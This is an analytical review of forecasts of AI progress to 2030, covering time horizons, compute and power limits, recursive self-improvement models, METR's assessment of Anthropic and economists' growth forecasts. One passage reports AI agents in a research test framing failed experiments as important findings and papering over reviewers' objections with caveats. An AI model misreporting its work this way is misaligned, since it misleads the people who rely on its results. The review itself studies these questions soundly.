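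Some people now estimate horizons indirectly from benchmark scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and a five-point increase has corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam reports that Todd used Anthropic's version of this index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate is close to METR's 27 hours but doesn't independently support it, because the conversion relies on METR's earlier results.

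### What about higher success rates?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May after METR had tested the Mythos preview, Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He argues that the tests would still leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required a success rate of 80% or 95%.

METR put the Mythos preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, which Naam rounds from the chart to about four hours. Naam's November chart still ends with that model, though his comparison with OpenAI's data implies roughly nine hours for the newest models. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

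If METR is right, requiring an 80% success rate only makes the forecast dates later. The 80% horizon would grow from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to a month in early 2028 at the faster rate, or in autumn 2029 at the slower one.

OpenAI's records of its own research are less encouraging. OpenAI reported that from March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures, with about three and six hours as the typical task lengths, gives the following rough horizons.

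| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

The agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but hardly more dependable on short ones. Naam also found slow growth in the 80% horizon between June and October, and argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. To complete month-long projects 80% of the time by the end of 2030, OpenAI's agents would need to double their 80% horizon every five and a half months from now on. That pace is slower than METR's current trend but more than three times as fast as these figures suggest.

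Four percentages are a weak basis for a trend, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of task lengths that those percentages cover. Some of the failures may also have occurred because researchers gave agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. No agent can complete an impossible task, so such tasks would lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% one. Even so, the percentages are the best public figures on real work over time, and they are a good reason not to assume that reliability will keep pace with METR's headline trend.

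*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite criticism. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so requiring AI to succeed at the same rate on tasks of every length sets a standard that fewer and fewer people could meet. Comparing AI's success rate with people's at each length gives faster growth than METR's trend and suggests that AI will match humans on these tasks in about 2026 or 2027. METR gives little weight to its human failure rates because its contractors had weak incentives to finish long tasks. This seems reasonable, since a contractor who gives up after six hours may be bored rather than unable to do the task.

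### What Epoch AI expected of 2030

In September 2025, Epoch AI published *What will AI look like in 2030?* (Owen, 2025), a broader extrapolation commissioned by Google DeepMind. It projects what would happen if companies kept increasing the inputs to AI, such as computing power and money, at the same pace. By 2030, AI investment would reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and the largest models would need gigawatts of power and thousands of times as much computing as GPT-4. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

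Owen also projected that by 2030 AI would be able to write complicated scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians put proofs into a form that a computer can check, and answer difficult questions about biology lab procedures. He expected the effects on society to lag behind these abilities, with a longer delay in drug development than in software.

AI has already passed the projection for mathematics, since it now finds important proofs as well as formalising them. The software projection has largely come true too, at least for programs that would take a person a day or so to write. METR's tests include hardly any biology, so they can't show how close AI is to meeting the biology projection. Passing a projection four years early means abilities have grown faster than Owen expected from the same inputs, but it doesn't show whether the inputs can keep growing.

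### Power

In a separate analysis of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the power needs and hardware costs of the largest ones had doubled every year. If that continued, the largest supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If it ran constantly, it would use about 79 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 2% of current American electricity consumption.

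The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies. They used about 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, from Asianet Newsable, reports that the agency attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities. Epoch AI's hypothetical supercomputer would use 8% of the projected 2030 total for data centres, so the world could power it, but finding a site would be difficult. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland already far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency doesn't expect developers to build all of them.

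LEAP's median expert also expected training and running AI to take 7% of American electricity in 2030, or about 300 terawatt-hours at present consumption. This agrees fairly well with the agency's projection. Three quarters of the worldwide increase is about 390 terawatt-hours, and the United States had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 data. If it kept that share, it would use about 290 of those terawatt-hours, in addition to whatever AI used there already.

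Both forecasts show fast growth that power shortages slow but don't stop. But the agency's total grows by only about 16% a year, while the power needs of the largest supercomputers have been doubling every year. Companies could keep up that pace for a while by concentrating more of the world's computing in a few enormous sites and using more efficient chips. They are more likely to have trouble connecting a particular site to power on time than to run out of electricity.

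### Chips and data

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The International Energy Agency also lists shortages of memory and of chip packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into a working unit. New factories take years to build, so a shortage in 2027 could slow progress even if companies had enough money and electricity.

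The difficulty with data has changed since developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. They can train models on problems they generate themselves, as long as they can reliably check the answers. Problems of this kind are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce in work such as choosing a research topic or managing a client. Longer tasks are also slower to learn from, because an agent may have to work for days before anyone knows whether it succeeded.

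Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, for a related reason. Horizons were increasing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before 2024. Companies had been rapidly increasing the small share of their computing that went to reinforcement learning. Once that share became large, they could no longer multiply the computing used for reinforcement learning without also multiplying their total computing. The November update shows no slowdown so far, but the argument still applies to 2027.

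METR also looked for obstacles inside Anthropic this autumn and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about the likely obstacles several times during the assessment. Even if correct, the finding covers only the first of the four years to the end of 2030.

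### Money

Spending is the input whose current growth is least likely to last until 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and that its computing costs are growing fourfold annually. Four more years at that rate would bring them to

$40 billion × 4⁴ ≈ $10 trillion a year

which is about a third of the whole American economy. Investors might provide such sums if AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work, but otherwise the growth must slow down well before then.

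How much this would slow AI depends on what has been driving its progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI's help with research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. If they are right, the 3.6-month doubling time will probably lengthen once budgets stop growing so fast. If the fast trend lasts one more year and the doubling time then lengthens to 12 months, the horizon at the end of 2030 would be about 2,300 hours, or 14 months of work, instead of 170 years.

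## Which forecasts expect AI to speed up its own development before 2030?

AI companies can't keep multiplying their spending until 2030, but AI could still improve faster and faster if AI systems took over the research that improves them. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, still working under human supervision. The 2030 forecasts that LEAP's experts gave in late 2025 suggest much slower change. AI is already speeding up research at some companies, so the main disagreement is about whether the speed-up will keep growing.

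### How the feedback would work

AI companies improve their models partly by using more computing power and partly by developing better algorithms, including training methods. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that each year over the past decade, investment in AI hardware grew about 2.5-fold, the computing power each dollar bought grew 1.5-fold, and better algorithms tripled what a given amount of computing power could achieve. Multiplied together, these gains come to about elevenfold a year. The argument that AI will speed up its own development is mostly about algorithms, because companies can improve them without waiting for new chip factories.

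Suppose a company's AI can do everything its human researchers do. The company runs as many copies as its chips allow, and the copies find ways to get the same results from less computing. It can then run more copies on the same chips, so the next improvement arrives sooner unless it is harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so research keeps speeding up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

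A single number, *r*, can describe this balance. Let each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research anyone has done so far, yield *r* doublings of software efficiency. Doubling efficiency again then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last doubling did. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so it does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

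times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |

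When *r* is 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than five years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues note that real systems hit obstacles long before growth becomes infinite, so it levels off in an S-shape. The formula is useful only for the first several doublings.

Progress could be very fast for a few years even if *r* is below 1. If the AI workforce were much larger than the human one it replaced, the first doubling might take weeks instead of months, and the slowdown wouldn't matter for some time.

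### AI researchers would have to share the chips

The formula's biggest omission is the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If a company doubles its AI workforce but not its chips, each AI researcher can run only half as many experiments. A simple adjustment is to assume that research speed is proportional to the size of the workforce raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1. When *a* is one half, doubling the workforce speeds up research by only 41%. For any *a*, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1/*a*.

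With *a* at one half, *r* would have to exceed 2 for an explosion. An *r* of 1.2, which was enough in the simple version, would make each doubling take 26% longer than the one before. This may be too pessimistic, because more efficient software also reduces the computing that many experiments need, and companies will keep buying chips. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and testing those takes a lot of computing however clever the researcher is.

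The value of *r* is very uncertain. In the data that Genewein and colleagues cite, algorithms became three to six times more efficient each year, which is 1.6 to 2.6 doublings. If research effort also doubled once a year, *r* would be between 1.6 and 2.6. But if effort should include the computing used for experiments, and this grew fourfold a year, as computing for the largest training runs did, then effort doubled twice a year and *r* would be between 0.8 and 1.3. The data are therefore compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on what counts as effort. *r* could also fall as researchers use up the easier ideas.

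### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model that tracks effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with software efficiency. As effective compute rises, AI automates more coding and develops better "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Both speed up research, which raises effective compute further. Each forecaster in the group runs the model with different assumptions.

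The model's first important milestone is the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

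The Automated Coder is a weaker standard than it sounds, because a company might rather lose its engineers than its AI even if the engineers still did valuable work that the AI couldn't do. A SAR is much more demanding because it has to manage without any human researchers.

### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose agents automate coding and then AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 was the year they had considered most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall years after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, because the cumulative probability takes longer to reach 50%.

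They moved their dates later around the start of 2026. *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article from Antena 3 relaying a report in The Guardian, gives the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, said progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

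By April the forecasts were getting earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reported that his colleague Eli Lifland's median had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. An August update moved the dates slightly earlier, and a November update moved them much earlier.

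| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Events of "AI 2027" | 2027 is the most likely year, but medians are later |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo, the earliest of the group) |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |
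| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. That assumption could be wrong. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

### titotal's criticism of the original model

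The original forecast relied partly on METR's time horizons and gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the last. In 2025, titotal criticised this assumption because it makes the horizon infinite within a few years from almost any starting point.

For example, suppose the next doubling takes five months and each one after it takes 10% less time. An AI system with a one-hour horizon would reach 167 hours, the length of the month-long software project, in 27 months. A system with a one-minute horizon would take 38 months. Its sixty-times-shorter horizon would delay it by only 11 months, compared with about 30 months if the doubling time stayed constant. Both systems would reach an infinite horizon after 50 months. The assumed shape of the curve therefore affects the date more than the measured abilities of AI do. titotal argued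 that there was little evidence for that shape.

Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but defended the idea of an accelerating curve. If the doubling time stayed constant, the horizon would never become infinite, as it would be for a system that can do tasks of any length. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show when or how sharply.

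The group has since moved closer to titotal's position. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons: it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether it would be finite, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They estimate how long the speed added by AI takes to double. For example, if uplift is 3, AI has added 2 to the engineers' original speed of 1. This method avoids infinite horizons, but it requires a good estimate of uplift, which is hard to get.

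### What METR found at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast in November mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including test results for unreleased models.

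METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

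The result depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also warned that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison, according to Infobae.

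METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. AI contributed mostly by assisting human researchers, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity isn't the same as the company's. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research had raised similar doubts about an earlier survey, asking what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

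The amount of code that staff write is a more objective measure, but still a difficult one to interpret. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa considered what it would mean if researchers wrote eight times as much code as before. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that the extra code was as good as the old. A standard economic formula then gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

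times as much research per person. Kwa found that every formula he tried gave more than 2, but others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. One reader objected that cheap code lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. If the extra code is mostly for experiments that nobody would previously have bothered to run, eight times as much of it could be worth far less than Kwa's calculation suggests.

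### What Anthropic removed

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could say only that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, the detailed description of the data, and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) The bottleneck analysis is the most relevant of these to the feedback argument, because it might have helped outsiders estimate *r* or the importance of computing power.

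Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what was causing the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

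Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. But METR did contradict Anthropic on at least one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Seeing more of the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

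### How a doubling becomes a forecast of 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives roughly this figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. If computing power matters as much as labour, a company's researchers would have to be about 2.9 times as productive (1.7²) to speed up all of its progress by a factor of 1.7.

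The forecasters had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, the model's probability that AI would be speeding up progress so much by November was below 4%, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group. The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
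| Extend the growth in speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but their agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems because several of the methods use recent figures from Anthropic. If those figures exaggerate AI's contribution, those methods' dates will all be too early.

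The full model gives the earliest date because it includes feedback, which the simple extrapolations leave out. However, a 1.7-fold speed-up had been very unlikely under the model, so either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Applying the same 80% share to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4. If the figure for all developers, 1.4, is closer to the truth, AI's contribution is about 1.3, which is at the top of the range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year. Lifland and colleagues also kept only the runs in which AI's contribution had been 1.2 in May, and these gave later dates. They described their attempts to explain the model's error as highly preliminary.

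Even some people who expect very fast progress think the group's forecasts go too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nobody had come close to one by the end of 2028. According to Mother Jones, Cotra, who works at METR, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The magazine describes the people making such forecasts as a small community, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had formed their views independently.

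### What OpenAI's figures add

OpenAI's records suggest a smaller acceleration. On the company's version of the capabilities index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. Both rates come from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The ratio isn't directly comparable with METR's 1.9, because the two periods overlap and Epoch AI's rate may already include some help from AI.

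Agents have nevertheless become much more useful to OpenAI's researchers, doubling their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. They succeeded on 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of attempts to launch a training run and 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports the company's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. If researchers learn what agents do well and give them more of that work, the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve.

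OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These answers allow a rough estimate of *a*. If research output depends on labour to the power *a* and on computing to the power 1 − *a*, and the two losses would do equal harm, then

0.6^*a* = 0.7^(1 − *a*)

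which gives an *a* of about 0.4. The answers also imply that agents make a team only about 1.2 times as productive (1/0.6^0.4), and that *r* would have to be about 2.4 for progress to accelerate on a fixed supply of chips. Quick answers to hypothetical questions can't support much weight. Still, it is interesting that people who use these agents every day value them far less by this measure than polls about personal productivity would suggest.

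OpenAI's researchers still come up with most of the ideas. Those who worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, credited people with every central idea they could name for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still attributed all the main ideas to people. Some staff complained that agents lack research taste, but one researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last much longer.

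### Can agents do open-ended research?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional computing for experiments, and full internet access, but couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would any conference submission.

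The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas similar to the original authors' and tested them on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially. When the ideas failed these weak tests, the agents presented the failures as important findings.

The agents also managed the projects badly. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. As instructed, they sent their drafts to AI reviewers, who found many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They also ignored the papers' length limits. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with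 GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

The sample is only two projects. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The models are several months old and the leading companies now have stronger ones, so the result is better evidence of what these agents found difficult than of what current agents can't do.

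These failures are compatible with METR's findings, since AI can greatly speed up human researchers without being able to run a project alone. They are harder to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's model. In the median run that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, AI had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. The agents in the case studies were far from that level, although the model is meant to describe the best systems inside a company. If research taste develops much more slowly than coding ability, companies could have an Automated Coder years before a SAR.

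### Company leaders' dates and goals

Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in "AI 2027", published in April 2025, that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

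The "intern" doesn't have to be reliable. A month after the announcement, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of tasks that would take a person a few hours. The automated researcher is a more modest goal than a SAR, because OpenAI says it would work under human supervision. Yet the AI Futures Project expects a SAR before OpenAI expects its automated researcher. If OpenAI is a good judge of its own progress, a SAR in 2027 is unlikely, at least at that company.

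Google's leaders have given no comparable date. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected this to increase over the next year. Like employees who make forecasts, these leaders have inside knowledge but also a financial interest in sounding optimistic.

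### The case for diminishing returns

Software could become much more efficient without AI becoming much more capable. In one scenario Genewein and colleagues consider, ability grows in proportion to effective compute, so exponential growth in effective compute produces exponential growth in ability. In another, each equal step in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same amount, so the same growth produces only steady progress. For example, if each step took ten times as much effective compute, a thousandfold increase by the end of the decade would bring three steps. In this second scenario, progress would speed up only if AI research kept accelerating.

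They think AI could reach the natural limits of current methods by the end of the decade, but could also continue to accelerate. They don't know which is closer to the truth, or when obstacles would begin to slow recursive improvement. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which is some evidence against an imminent slowdown. But AI has only recently begun to contribute much to research, so diminishing returns have had little time to appear.

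### What LEAP's experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute designed Wave 4 of LEAP to find out whether experts expect AI to cause an explosion in its own abilities. The panel answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Many of the questions were about signs one would expect if AI were taking over research, such as better coding and companies that need very few employees.

The median expert expected the top AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, an increase of about 40% in five years. Experts gave a 50% chance that at least three companies worth $10 billion or more would have no more than five full-time employees each by the end of 2032, but only a 5% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027. They expected the capacity of large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030. These forecasts suggest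 that the industry will grow fast, but not that AI will replace nearly all skilled staff within a few years.

The experts greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at coding. Their median forecast for the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader pointed out that the hard set then had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. A quarter of superforecasters had predicted a best score of at least 60% by 2030.

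This mistake is a reason to expect AI to automate coding sooner than the panel thought. It is weaker evidence about the rest of AI research, because a computer can check the answers to programming puzzles, while the agents in the case studies failed at deciding which experiments were worth doing.

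## What will limit the use of autonomous AI by 2030?

AI agents may be able to do many jobs years before most employers trust them to do them. An agent might make too many mistakes on long tasks, or produce work that takes people too long to check. Its owner might have to pay for any damage it causes, regulators might forbid it, and companies often need years to reorganise around a new technology. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that economists expect AI to become much more capable by 2030, but the American economy to grow by only about 2.5% a year, close to its recent rate.

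### How small errors add up

Suppose that an agent needs 100 steps to finish a task, gets each step right 99% of the time, and fails if it gets even one wrong. If its errors are independent of one another, its chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

With 1,000 steps, the chance of success falls to about one in 23,000. Small improvements in reliability therefore make a big difference. An agent that got 99.9% of steps right would complete the 100-step task 90% of the time.

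This calculation is too pessimistic for agents that can recover from errors. A coding agent can run a test and, if it fails, rewrite the faulty line. If the agent makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error. It then completes the task 90% of the time, the same rate as the agent that makes a tenth as many errors.

METR's results also suggest that agents don't fail at a constant rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If its risk of failure had been the same in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, and it would have completed 6% of 19-hour tasks. METR's curve instead puts its 80% horizon at 27 minutes and its success rate on 19-hour tasks at about 30%. The model was therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply, but much more reliable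 on long ones. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 always completed some tasks and always failed others of similar length.

An agent can recover from an error only if it notices the error in time to undo it. It can rewrite a line of code, but it can't easily get back a payment to the wrong supplier or repair the damage from an offensive email to a customer. So companies can safely give agents more freedom in programming than in work where mistakes take effect immediately.

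### Who checks the work, and who pays for mistakes?

If an agent sometimes fails, someone has to find out when. Suppose a programmer gives an agent the month-long software project, which would take her 167 hours, and has to do it herself if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *s* and she needs *v* hours to check the result, she should expect to spend

*v* + (1 − *s*) × 167

hours on the project. Using the agent saves her time only if *v* is less than *s* × 167. For an agent that succeeds half the time, she must be able to check a month's work in under 84 hours. For one that succeeds one time in nine, she has less than 19 hours. This ignores what the agent costs to run, and assumes that she can always recognise a bad program.

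Many programs come with tests that do much of the checking. In other work, such as making a hiring decision or planning to enter a new market, people may not know for years whether the result was good. An experienced manager can judge a plan to enter a market, but doing so properly may take her almost as long as writing her own. AI systems could help her check it, but she would first need a reason to trust them.

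A company also has to consider who will pay if an agent does harm. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* describes a lawsuit by a cyclist who was severely hurt in a crash with a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco. She claims that the car stopped beside a bike lane where stopping wasn't allowed, and that a passenger opened a door into her path. The driver of an ordinary taxi might take some of the blame, but a robotaxi has no driver, so the company that runs it is the obvious one to sue. Companies and their insurers have long experience with employees' mistakes but little with agents', so they may keep people in charge even where an agent would make fewer errors.

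### What economists expect from more capable AI

Karger and colleagues wanted to know whether people disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about what AI will be able to do, or because they expect different consequences from the same abilities. From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

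Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, using scenarios similar to LEAP's. They then forecast the economy, first allowing for everything they thought might happen and then assuming that one of the scenarios had come true. Karger and colleagues told them that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that law, social norms or technical difficulties might delay its use.

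On average, economists gave a 47.4% chance to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress, or 61.4% in total. That total is an average probability, not the share of economists who expect one of these outcomes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days.

The table shows the median economist's forecasts. Growth is the yearly average for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

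| | 2025 | 2030, overall | 2030, if progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

Much of the fall in participation comes from an ageing population. To isolate the part due to AI, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which participation is 59.2% in 2050. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people at the current population, which they round to 10 million. For 2030, the difference is 2.2 points, or about six million people.

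The economists' forecasts of AI and growth are consistent with each other. If growth is 3.3% with rapid progress, which has a 14% chance, and *g* otherwise, then overall growth of 2.5% requires

0.14 × 3.3% + 0.86 × *g* = 2.5%

so *g* is about 2.4%, the same as in 2025. (This is approximate because it mixes averages and medians.) Economists can therefore expect a lot from AI and still forecast ordinary growth, because they think that even rapid progress would add less than one percentage point.

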